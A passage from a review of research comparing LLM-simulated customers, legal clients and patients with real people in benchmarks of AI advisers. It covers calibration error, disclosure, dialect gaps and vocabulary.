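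Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour produced the opposite error, with the adviser doing worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models struggling to follow complex instructions, and the models' low index scores (46.9 to 67.2) support this. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

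The adviser's success with people may be slightly overstated. A language model screened the human conversations, and the team kept only those that passed for effort and role-play. Some screening is sensible with paid volunteers, but when the team tested the model on 51 conversations that a researcher had already labelled, it rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject confused or careless customers, the true gap is larger than 14 points.

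A correct database is also a narrow definition of success. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The 14-point gap is a good measure of how far simulation can inflate a benchmark score, but a poor guide to how satisfied customers would be. Using a model's ratings doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-5.1 rated the adviser's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

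### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the adviser.

The team first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o playing both the adviser and the customer. They then sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the adviser completed them, from never to every time. They took three tasks from each level, so the adviser's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

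With participants in the United States, the adviser succeeded 45.2% of the time. A difference of about five points looks reassuring, but larger errors at different levels partly cancelled out. To measure them, Seshadri and colleagues adapted *expected calibration error*, a statistic for checking whether predicted probabilities match what happens:

Calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|

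The formula takes the absolute difference between the two success rates at each difficulty level i and weights it by wᵢ, the share of human attempts made at that level. Errors in opposite directions therefore add up instead of cancelling out.

Two of the six levels show how errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a plain average. On the tasks that the adviser never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people, an error of 30.8 points. On those it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with people, an error of 21.0 points in the opposite direction. With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points. The average success rates, however, are 30.0% with simulated customers and 34.9% with people, less than five points apart. Across all six levels, the calibration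 error was 15.1 points.

Simulation thus understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. The understatement is partly a product of the design. Simulated success on the hardest tasks was 0%, so any human success had to count as an understatement. Five runs are also too few to identify impossible tasks, because a task that the adviser would complete a fifth of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing in all five. The overstatement at the 60% level is harder to attribute to the design, although it comes from only three tasks. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

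The choice of simulator can also change the result. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Because of this variation, and because the fine-tuned models made GPT-5.2 look worse than it did with people, developers have no standard correction to apply. They would need to know the size and direction of the error for their own simulator and mix of tasks.

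In the 18-task comparison, simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human customers, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. The two groups were similar in average message length and number of turns.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the adviser alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, those shares were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who read only the simulated failures would see many of the adviser's mistakes but too few of real users' misunderstandings and half-followed instructions.

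### Dialect, age and country

The simulated results matched some groups of people much better than others. Among participants in the United States, the calibration error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The adviser completed 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The simulated average was 50%, close to the first figure but more than 10 points above the second.

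The difference in success remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They can't say how much dialect itself contributed, because all the speakers they recruited of one variety were White and all those of the other were Black. Participants also classified their own dialect. Even so, a developer who relied on the simulated score would have missed a serious inequality in how well the adviser served its users.

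The gap in success between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English widened with age, from about 8 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 to nearly 19 among those aged 55 and over. In the older group, the adviser completed 52.1% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only 22 people.

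Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the adviser succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences were not statistically significant. The calibration errors were 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. Random variation tends to inflate a sum of absolute errors, especially in groups as small as these (about 40 people), so the ranking of the three countries is weak evidence of real differences between them.

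Telling the simulator where its customer came from did not reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers gave simulated customers a typical local name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos, the error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

### Customers who can walk away

Both studies gave people a goal to pursue. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, objects that such role-players can't show how real customers lose interest, because someone told to buy a flight never decides against it.

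Chen instead used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI system and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking partners for their children. Of the conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen cut off each conversation in a sample of 374 at up to three points, gave a simulator the text so far, and compared the simulator's next message with the customer's actual message. A language model classified both messages.

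Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. Among customers who paid, the figures were much closer, at 16.0% and 13.6%. A model labeled the messages, and labels from a second model, made by a different company, showed the same pattern. The customers all came from a single service.

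Chen concludes that simulators can't tell which customers should disengage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that simulators resist too little overall. The simulator had only the conversation and a demographic profile, while the real parents also knew their own budgets and doubts. Even a simulator that produced exactly the right mix of replies to each conversation would therefore seem too keen compared with the people who later walked away, and too reluctant compared with those who later paid.

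Something similar happened when Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error almost disappeared, but the simulator remained slightly too keen when simulating non-buyers and became too resistant when simulating buyers. The instruction made the simulator more useful to developers testing how an adviser copes with a realistic mix of customers, but it did not help the simulator reproduce a particular person's decision.

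### Simulated legal clients

No known study directly compares simulated clients with real people seeking legal or financial advice. Tests of legal chatbots have mostly measured what the models know, for example with bar exam scores, according to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026). *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer may leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter.

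*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions with 16 undergraduates, eight studying law and eight with no legal background. Each student read about a Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as though they were the plaintiff. Each did this for 50 cases. Legal experts had already picked out two details in each case that were essential to the outcome.

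The lay students included 68.1% of these details and the law students 86.6%, although their messages were of similar length. At least one of the two details was missing from 44% of the lay students' messages and 21% of the law students'. Part of the difference may be due to memory, since law students know what to look for when they read a case. A real plaintiff has lived with the dispute for months and may remember the facts well but not recognise their importance. Each group had only eight students, so the percentages could change considerably in a larger study.

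The researchers also tested advisers on the incomplete messages. Three models, including GPT-5.4, told the user the information was inadequate in only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies and predicted the verdict anyway in 34.4% to 41.3%. One student described a neighbour taking 500 bundles of cornstalks but left out the terms about them in a signed settlement. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the student could "absolutely" sue for the loss.

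For their main test, Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the students with a simulated client that answers an adviser's questions from a list of key facts. Two legal experts checked it on 72 cases. The client gave correct and sufficient answers to 94.4% of direct questions and 91.7% of indirect ones. When the experts removed the relevant fact from its instructions, it properly expressed uncertainty 93.1% of the time. These checks are more thorough than most, but they compare the simulated client with its case file. The students never answered an adviser's questions, so nobody knows how often their replies would have been as useful.

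The simulated client's reliability affects the result. The researchers scored each adviser's predictions against 432 real judgments on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 from incomplete consultations, 0.518 after questioning the simulated client, and 0.646 from complete consultations. The improvement after questioning shows that asking questions helps when the client can answer them.

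Real clients can also be wrong about their own case, and *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its simulator. For 461 Chinese and American cases, legal experts wrote each fact twice, once as the client believed it and once as the court record had it. The simulated client works only from the first version. It also adopts one of four styles (cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial), adapted from the Interpersonal Circumplex, a psychological model of how people relate to others. Each style changes how much the client volunteers and how far it relies on or resists the adviser's guidance. The best of 26 advisers, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning, and models did worse with dependent or withdrawn clients. However, withdrawn people may not withhold the same things as withdrawn simulated clients.

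The role prompt in *Ready Jurist One* (2025) gives the simulated client a list of questions to ask in a fixed order and allows the conversation to end only when the lawyer has dealt with all of them. A real client may not know what to ask and can leave at any time.

Some legal studies include people, but not as clients. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes its simulations as indistinguishable from real mediation on most criteria. However, the "real" versions were legal experts' reconstructions of 20 disputes, so they are weak evidence of how the parties themselves would talk. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with people on 25 judgments about what counts as reasonable behaviour in law. The models' answers generally agreed with people's, but the participants were judging conduct rather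 than explaining a problem of their own.

*LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public directly used a legal advice tool based on GPT-4. Frank Bold, which offers legal information to the Czech public, made the tool available from 3 May to 10 June 2023. The experiment had no simulated users for comparison, and the team changed the tool's instructions and sources during the experiment.

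### Simulated investors

Financial researchers have compared models with individual investors, but they compared trading decisions. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce a person's trades over time. The models captured some of a person's general tendency to trade, but a simple rule that people will keep doing what they did recently was hard to beat. Agreement fell further when the models had to match whether the person bought or sold, and which assets. Models that looked similar on trading activity could also end up with very different portfolios.

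*Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) asked participants to rate how well the model's explanations matched their own reasoning, which the legal studies did not do. It also warns that a model that reproduces overall patterns won't necessarily match a particular investor's decisions. Neither study required the simulated investor to explain a financial problem to an adviser.

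## How fully people and simulators describe the problem

A simulated patient has the whole case in its prompt, so it doesn't have to recall the details from memory. Developers have also trained the underlying model to give answers that people rate as helpful, and people usually rate full answers higher than partial ones. An instruction to talk like a patient has to counteract that training.

A layperson describing a health problem has to notice each relevant fact, remember it, judge it worth mentioning and find words for it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a study of people asking AI systems about their own health, points out that laypeople may not know what to share when they want to find a cause. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes questions that are clearly worded but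 lack the personal facts needed to answer them. For example, the right answer to "Can I take ibuprofen?" is different for someone with kidney disease.

### Four ways a description can fail

*Omission* means a relevant fact never comes up. The person may not realise it matters, like the Oxford participant who didn't say where the gallstone pain was, or may prefer to keep it private. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis with difficult simulated patients, cites research in which 60–81% of patients reported withholding relevant information from clinicians. A direct question will often bring out a fact the person thought unimportant, but may not if the fact embarrasses them.

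*Vagueness* means that a fact is mentioned too loosely to be useful. *Think Like a Doctor* imitated it by telling its simulated patients to be vague about a symptom's location, character, duration and onset, and about what made it better or worse. Vagueness can also hide a dangerous plan. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote a case in which a man with stomach pain says he is going to "drink and sleep". He means alcohol, but one adviser assumed he meant water and approved of small sips.

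*Wrong framing* means presenting the problem as something it isn't. One of Hua and colleagues' patients opens by suggesting food poisoning when the facts point to a diabetic emergency, and another suggests a pulled muscle when they point to a blood clot. Wrong framing can do more harm than leaving information out because it gives the adviser a reason not to ask further questions.

*Late disclosure* means that the person mentions a relevant fact only after the adviser has given advice. This does no harm if the person stays to read the correction, but they may leave before then, and a test that scores only the last reply will miss that problem.

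Simulated patients tend to err in the opposite direction, by oversharing, as the simulated customers did in the shopping tasks.

### Answers to the same questions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, measured oversharing on 58 cases. They took the doctor's questions from written dialogues with standardised patients, asked several models the same questions in the same order, and scored the replies on eight criteria from 0 to 100. On "controlled disclosure", the criterion for giving only what the doctor asked for, the human dialogues scored 98.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.0, GPT-4o 88.9 and the small Qwen3-8B 84.3. They attribute oversharing to simulators interpreting the question and writing the answer in a single step. Their own simulator, which selects the relevant fact first, scored 98.2.

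The human dialogues came from two training books for standardised patients, so they show how an actor should disclose a case. One criterion scores whether the patient waits to be asked before giving information. Another scores whether replies include everything essential, and GPT-4o slightly outscored the human dialogues on it (98.1 against 97.9). A layperson who can't remember when the pain began would lose marks on the second criterion. A simulator that scores well on both is ideal for an examination, but most real patients don't answer this way.

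*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also held the questions constant. The researchers took 21 transcripts of people acting out respiratory cases and had ten models answer the clinician's lines in place of the people. They measured how similar in meaning each reply was to the clinician's preceding line, with 1 as the highest score. On one measure, the human replies averaged 0.60 and the models averaged between 0.67 and 0.73. Every model also scored higher than the people on a second measure.

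Some of that difference may reflect only the form of the replies, because a bare "yeah" has little in common with the question before it. Length can't explain all of it, since GPT-4o's replies were slightly shorter than the human ones and still stayed closer to the question. People who stray from the question may leave it unanswered, or mention something useful that nobody asked about. So an adviser that relies on direct questions will probably get more information from a simulated patient than from a person.

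### Counselling sessions with students and simulated clients

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) examines whole conversations in German. In 64 text chats, a student counselled another student playing a client. In 74 more, a student counselled a client simulated by Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, using the same case studies. An automatic classifier sorted every sentence by its function.

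| Share of sentences | With human clients | With simulated clients |
|---|---|---|
| Client: clarifying the problem | 59.07% | 45.47% |
| Client: help and problem-solving | 10.67% | 17.63% |
| Client: closing formalities | 5.95% | 11.95% |
| Counsellor: reflecting on facts | 26.07% | 36.37% |
| Counsellor: steering the session | 23.20% | 12.17% |
| Counsellor: help and problem-solving | 17.62% | 18.58% |

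Rudolph and colleagues attribute the results in the first two rows to simulated clients readily disclosing the problems written in their prompt early on, after which the conversation moved to solutions. The timing fits this explanation. Human clients explained a lot at first and then gradually less, while simulated clients turned to solutions and sources of support in the second half.

The percentages don't measure how many facts a client gave. A client could spend 59% of their sentences on the problem because they were slow to reach the point or because they had more to say about it. Part of the gap also comes from the simulated clients' long closing formalities, and excluding these shrinks the difference in problem clarification from 13.6 percentage points to about 11.

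The counsellors also behaved differently with simulated clients. They spent a larger share of their sentences going over facts, especially early in the session, and about half as large a share steering the conversation as they did with human clients. They asked human clients more detailed questions about the past, such as what things had been like when the couple argued less. An AI adviser may well adjust in the same way. If so, its sessions with simulated clients are weak evidence of how it would draw out someone who explains things slowly.

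Part of the difference in steering arises because the category included reminders about the time limit and requests to take turns typing, which a counsellor hardly needs with a model that only replies after each message. The two sets of role-plays also had different counsellors. The human role-plays came from a social work degree, while the simulated ones came from an online counselling course and a different programme at a partner university. Differences in training could have produced some of the contrast in the counsellors' behaviour.

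The role-players were students as well. Laypeople might take even longer to explain a problem, so the study could understate the gap between simulated clients and the public.

Mixtral does not represent current simulators well. It dates from 2023, and the team ran it in a compressed form that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues' comparison it was the wordiest model, averaging 89.7 words a turn against 12.9 for the human role-players. It can't have been nearly so wordy in the counselling chats, where messages from both sides together averaged 28.6 words. Newer models also disclose early, judging by the scores that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report, but the exact percentages may be specific to Mixtral.

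### Two dental patients and ChatGPT

*Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Case Simulation in Temporomandibular Disorder Education* (Rodrigues-Pereira, Dias-Calças and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-3.5 with what its subtitle calls "real patients". Thirty dental students in Brazil took a history from each by text, at least 30 days apart, without knowing which was which.

The two human patients really had the conditions they described, one jaw-muscle pain and the other an inflamed tooth nerve. The researchers chose the jaw patient partly for good communication skills. They briefed both patients thoroughly and asked them to answer clearly, sincerely and objectively, so both were prepared to describe their problems well. With only two patients, the study also can't distinguish how patients generally talk from how these two talk.

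Even so, the students had to work harder with the human patients, asking them an average of 6.7 follow-up questions, compared with 4.6 for ChatGPT. The human patients also had to reformulate their answers more often, 1.5 times compared with 0.8. ChatGPT gave 231 pieces of relevant information in total and the human patients gave 167, although ChatGPT used only about 8% more words. It had been prompted not to give details until a student asked for them.

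Some of the difference in relevant information may arise because the human patients and the simulators drew on different facts. One human patient reported that the pain "started when I entered college", but both written cases describe 45-year-olds whose pain began within the previous two months, so this patient was probably speaking from personal history.

Students only had to decide whether each case was a jaw disorder. With the human patients, they were right in 53.3% of the jaw cases and 60% of the tooth cases, compared with 20% and 33.3% with ChatGPT. The abstract reports no significant difference in accuracy, but the discussion describes success as significantly higher with the human patients. Both statements could be true. The percentages correspond to 15 students per case, which is too few to establish a difference in either case alone. When the two cases are combined, students were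 right 17 times out of 30 with the human patients and 8 times out of 30 with ChatGPT, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

More information was therefore associated with worse diagnoses. Students who guessed would have got about half right, so something may have misled those who questioned ChatGPT. Each case included a misleading symptom: the jaw patient felt the pain near a tooth, and the tooth patient had a clicking jaw. A simulator that reports these symptoms clearly might mislead students. The study can't confirm this, but its results undermine the assumption that fuller disclosure always makes a case easier to solve.

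### Sparse first messages

Hua and colleagues tested how language models give advice when a patient's first message contains almost no information. Physicians wrote the four cases, which start with misspelled fragments such as "chest hurt" and reveal the danger over the next few messages. In July 2026, the team ran every case on three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models received only the patient's messages in one condition, and in the other they also received a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving any advice.

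Each condition included 12 pairings of a case with a model. The first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of the 12 pairings without the instruction, and in none with it.

Eight of the uninstructed models' 12 first replies contained at least three questions that bore on urgency, but the models often gave advice in the same message. A patient who stopped reading early could have left with a plan to rest and eat toast. The exception was the opening "Chest hurt", to which all three models responded with warnings and questions. The models gave advice early when the opening sounded harmless, which is when wrong framing does harm.

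In a fixed script, the patient reveals the decisive facts at set points, however little the adviser asks. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated two cases with a simulated patient that answered only the adviser's questions, in very short replies. The patient with supposed food poisoning had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Before a scripted line revealed this, the diabetes came out in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. In the blood-clot case, the recent long car journey came out in all six runs.

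The instruction got the models to ask questions before giving advice, but they didn't reliably ask the most important one. Every model recognised the danger once the patient said they had skipped insulin, so the models, like those in the Oxford trial, did not lack medical knowledge.

Hua and colleagues chose a small set of cases to demonstrate the problem and ran each once per model and condition. They included no human patients, and no harmless cases to test whether the instruction makes advisers question people needlessly. The same team defined the expected answers and reviewed the transcripts. The 9 out of 12 result shows that the failure is easy to provoke, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

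### Real health questions in chat logs

Real people's opening messages are often short too. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) extracted about 11,000 health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. User messages averaged 24 tokens, or fewer than 20 words. Users sent one message in 55% of the conversations and two in another 18%. Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of interaction, including descriptions of the user's own situation.

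Researchers can't measure directly from logs how much people leave out, because they don't know what each user would have said if asked. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of incomplete context but no overall rate. In one, a user asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something to act on. Users who left after one message may have left out similar facts.

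Leading questions ask whether a particular drug will work for a condition, rather than what the best treatment is. They made up about 23% of the messages seeking a treatment recommendation. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them. Both judged 18 (24%) to be asking for something inappropriate, and they disagreed about another 18. Someone who asks a leading question has already settled on a diagnosis and treatment and wants only approval. A simulated patient whose prompt lists symptoms and asks for help has no reason to ask this way.

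The logs are an imperfect sample of patients, because some users were probably students or researchers and all the conversations are in English. A language model also did most of the labelling. But exchanges were also short in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which analysed 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot across 956 healthcare visits, so at least three quarters of the visits involved a single message. Two thirds of the messages were about symptoms, where a missing detail can change the answer.

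People say more when the adviser asks questions, provided they notice them. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people put their own health questions to two versions of an AI system. The ordinary version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked a question in 10% of its first replies, while the version the team had trained to seek context did so in 96%. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, their conversations averaged 3.3 turns with the ordinary version and 5.0 with the one trained to seek context.

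In an earlier round of the same research, only one of ten participants directly answered the AI's questions, which appeared at varying points in long replies. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. In the first round, all ten had answered a version that held back its advice and only asked questions for several turns. A simulated patient processes the entire reply every time, so tests with simulated patients will tend to overrate an adviser that puts its key question at the end of a long answer.

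People can also learn to describe a problem better. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary and interview study, patients used language models to work out what to tell or ask their doctors. A simulator calibrated on first-time users may therefore describe problems more vaguely than experienced users do.

### An invented case with ten facts

This illustrative case is loosely based on Hua and colleagues' blood-clot scenario. A woman's (1) left calf has been sore (2) since yesterday and (3) feels worse when she walks. (4) Only that calf is swollen. She (5) took a nine-hour coach journey two days ago, (6) uses a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen, (7) played tennis at the weekend, (8) is 34, (9) has no chest pain or breathlessness, and (10) has had some relief from painkillers. Facts 4, 5 and 6 are decisive because together they make a clot in a leg vein a serious possibility.

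The simulated patient gives the first five facts in its two opening sentences. It adds facts 6, 9 and 10 when asked about medicines and breathing, and the remaining two when asked about injuries and age.

The layperson first says that her leg is sore and she probably pulled it at tennis. When the adviser asks how it feels, she says that it hurts to walk and the leg looks "a bit puffy". She says that it's just the left calf only after the adviser asks whether both legs are puffy. In her fourth message, she asks whether she can go to work and mentions in passing that the pain started the day after a long coach trip.

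| Patient's message | Simulated patient: facts known (decisive) | What the adviser can conclude | Layperson: facts known (decisive) | What the adviser can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 (2) | Possible clot, needs checking today | 2 (0) | Probably a pulled muscle |
| Second | 8 (3) | Stronger suspicion of a clot, same advice | 3 (0) | Probably a pulled muscle, swelling unclear |
| Third | 10 (3) | No change | 4 (1) | Pulled muscle or clot, more questions needed |
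| Fourth | Not needed | No change | 6 (2) | Possible clot, needs checking today |

The layperson's account contains all four failures. She starts with the wrong frame, describes the swelling vaguely, discloses the journey late and never mentions the pill. The adviser still gives the right advice, but only because she stays for four messages. If she had stopped after the first reply, as many users in the chat logs did, she would have left believing she had pulled a muscle.

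Suppose a developer compares two advisers on this case. One asks about swelling and recent travel before giving advice, and the other answers the first message immediately. Both recommend a same-day check for the simulated patient, but the second adviser tells the layperson to rest the muscle.

Recent AI advisers can still depend on the user to volunteer information. In an example from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test that varies the simulated user, GPT-6 Sol gave one user the more focused answer they requested but did not obtain some of the missing medical history. When another simulated user volunteered that information, the model used it.

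## Vocabulary and style, and whether readers can tell simulated patients from people

A simulated patient and a layperson can report the same fact in different words. "I'm coughing up gunk" and "I have a productive cough with green sputum" describe much the same symptom, but the second is closer to the medical text that advisers learned from. If simulated patients talk like medical records, an adviser could do better with them than with laypeople who give it the same information.

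### How clinical terms reach a simulated layperson

The most obvious source of a simulated patient's wording is the written case. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a structured script for each of 44 simulated patients with breathing problems. One script describes the main complaint as a cough "that brings up gunk" but also mentions sputum, exertion and the drug lisinopril, so the model can use either everyday or clinical wording.

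Like the simulator in *DischargeBench*, others have to translate clinical material into everyday speech. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a system for training AI doctors on simulated cases, a patient with low health literacy might say "the little white heart pill" instead of naming atenolol and its dose. The role prompt in *MedEasy* (2026), a tool for teaching consultation skills, also includes an instruction to put medical terms into lay language. These instructions suggest that clinical wording sometimes comes through in simulated patients' speech.

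The source material seems to affect how the conversation sounds. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) compared real consultations in India and the United States with acted ones and ones written by language models. When the models worked from a clinical note, the history-taking stayed close to the case, but the dialogue lost everyday expressions and the switching between languages that is common in Indian clinics. A single model wrote both sides of some of these dialogues, so the effect may be different when a simulated patient answers a separate adviser.

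Simulated patients can also pick up clinical words from the adviser. In a consultation that Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues print in full, the doctor asks about sputum, and the simulated patient uses the word five times in its next four replies. The word may have been in the patient's script, so we can't tell from the transcript where the patient got it. But if simulated patients do echo clinicians, that would help explain a result from the comparison of ten models by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, in which every model's replies stayed closer to the clinician's preceding line than the human replies did.

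People also repeat a doctor's words, so some echoing is realistic. The larger problem is that a simulated patient nearly always understands the question. An adviser that asks whether a pain "radiates" will usually get a usable answer and lose no marks for jargon, while a layperson might guess at the meaning and answer a different question. *MedEasy* accounts for part of this by requiring its simulated patient to seem unfamiliar with the terminology if a student asks it to summarise its "past medical history".

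Models also tend to talk in a particular style, whatever the script contains. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared model-written conversations with human ones and found that the models used more words associated with reasoning, such as "think", "know" and "because", while people wrote more informally. The conversations were not medical, but a simulated patient who explains the logic of their own symptoms would fit this pattern.

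Asking a model for plain language doesn't fully solve this. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which tested how patients' phrasing affects answers about treatments, used a model to rewrite technical terms at about a ten-year-old's reading level. The researchers then edited 134 of the 363 treatment terms (37%) and 104 of the 363 condition terms (29%), mainly to match expressions that people use in real health questions. For example, they wrote "MS" for multiple sclerosis. People who live with a disease often use its abbreviation, so lay speech isn't always the simplest version of clinical speech.

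### Few direct counts of medical and legal terms

Few studies have tested whether simulated patients sound too clinical by counting the medical terms that they and laypeople use on the same cases. Shailya and colleagues put medical vocabulary in patients' turns at 13% in real Indian consultations and 16% in acted ones. Health professionals write or perform many acted consultations, which could explain the higher figure. But a language model did much of the labelling, and a three-point difference could easily come from labelling errors.

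Most of the other evidence consists of experts' impressions. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, a study of a Malay-language simulator for practising history-taking, experts complained of too much formal or medical terminology. They suggested phrases patients would use instead, such as "ubat kencing manis" for diabetes medicine and "seram sejuk" for chills. They also objected to simulated patients describing the site or spread of pain in anatomical terms. For *DischargeBench*, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated, among other things, whether each one's language suited its assigned level of health literacy. Such ratings can identify a patient who is obviously too articulate, but they don't measure how much the vocabulary differs from that of real people with limited literacy.

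The evidence for legal simulators is weaker. The role prompt in *LegalWorld* (2026) sets a client's legal literacy to high, medium or low, and a client with low literacy is supposed to understand the case through personal experience and an intuitive sense of fairness. This is the designers' idea of how such a client sounds, and they would need transcripts of laypeople to check it. In *LexPilot*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an adviser could extract hidden facts from the simulated client merely by mentioning a relevant legal concept, and found that the adviser rarely could. This suggests that the client does not disclose facts too easily, but the test did not measure how many legal terms the client uses.

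The claim that simulated patients use too much expert vocabulary is therefore plausible, but it has been measured less well than the claim that they disclose too much. Several studies have tested disclosure by asking people and simulators the same questions and comparing what they revealed. The best-documented differences in vocabulary are in how varied the words are, and a person can use varied words without using medical terms.

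### Models compared with doctors playing patients

The ten-model comparison and the study of 44 simulated patients, both from the University of Texas at Dallas, are the most detailed studies of style. They took their human dialogue from the same collection of transcripts, in which resident doctors played patients for senior medical students in Canada. The papers call these doctors "simulated patients", which suggests actors, and the abstract of the 44-patient study calls them "real patients".

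Transcripts in which doctors play the patients are a poor standard for lay vocabulary. A doctor pretending to have a cough may say "gunk", but knows the word "sputum" and what the student needs to hear. A model could match these transcripts perfectly and still sound more clinical than laypeople do.

In the ten-model comparison, the replies were generally close in content to the human originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the closest, and Mixtral 8x7B was the furthest away. Annotators had extracted the patients' scripts from the same transcripts as the human replies, so the result mostly shows that the models kept to their scripts.

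All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the doctors, who tended to repeat themselves. The doctors averaged 1.12 interjections per turn, including fillers and hesitations, compared with 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the closest model, and only 0.48 for Mistral Small 24B. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made almost no difference.

An automatic classifier labelled 69.3% of the doctors' replies emotionally neutral. The neutral share of the models' replies was 18.3 percentage points lower on average, and they expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. The disgust figures may be unreliable, because the classifier also found disgust in 13.5% of the doctors' replies, and in conversations about coughing it may have labelled mentions of mucus as disgust.

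No model was the most human-like on every measure. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the length of the doctors' replies, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to how often the doctors repeated words.

GPT-4o showed the same pattern in the study of 44 simulated patients. It used fewer words than the doctors (27,517 against 30,371) but more distinct words (1,660 against 1,559), and it used fewer interjections (2,126 against 2,651). The difference in hesitations alone may be larger, because part-of-speech software commonly counts "yes" and "no" as interjections, and the simulated patient in the printed consultation starts most of its answers with one or the other.

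Missing hesitations matter less for a chatbot than these numbers suggest, because the human dialogue is transcribed speech and people who type to an adviser seldom write "um". They make spelling mistakes and leave sentences unfinished. For a text-based adviser, the repetitive vocabulary is probably more relevant, and it also appears outside this set of transcripts. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that almost all simulated patients with depression used more varied vocabulary and wrote much longer messages than human patients with depression. The human patients also differed more from one another.

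### How wording changes the advice

These differences may matter because several experiments suggest that advisers respond to style as well as facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without meaning to change the medical content. They inserted typos and extra spaces, added uncertain or colourful language, and swapped or removed indications of gender. Zewe reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that the changes could make models' treatment recommendations less accurate. MIT News reports that even extra white space made a meaningful difference to the responses.

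A change of wording might reasonably change a doctor's advice too, so Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*. For each case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original text counted as the correct answer. The tone experiments used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and a set of cancer cases that GPT-4 wrote.

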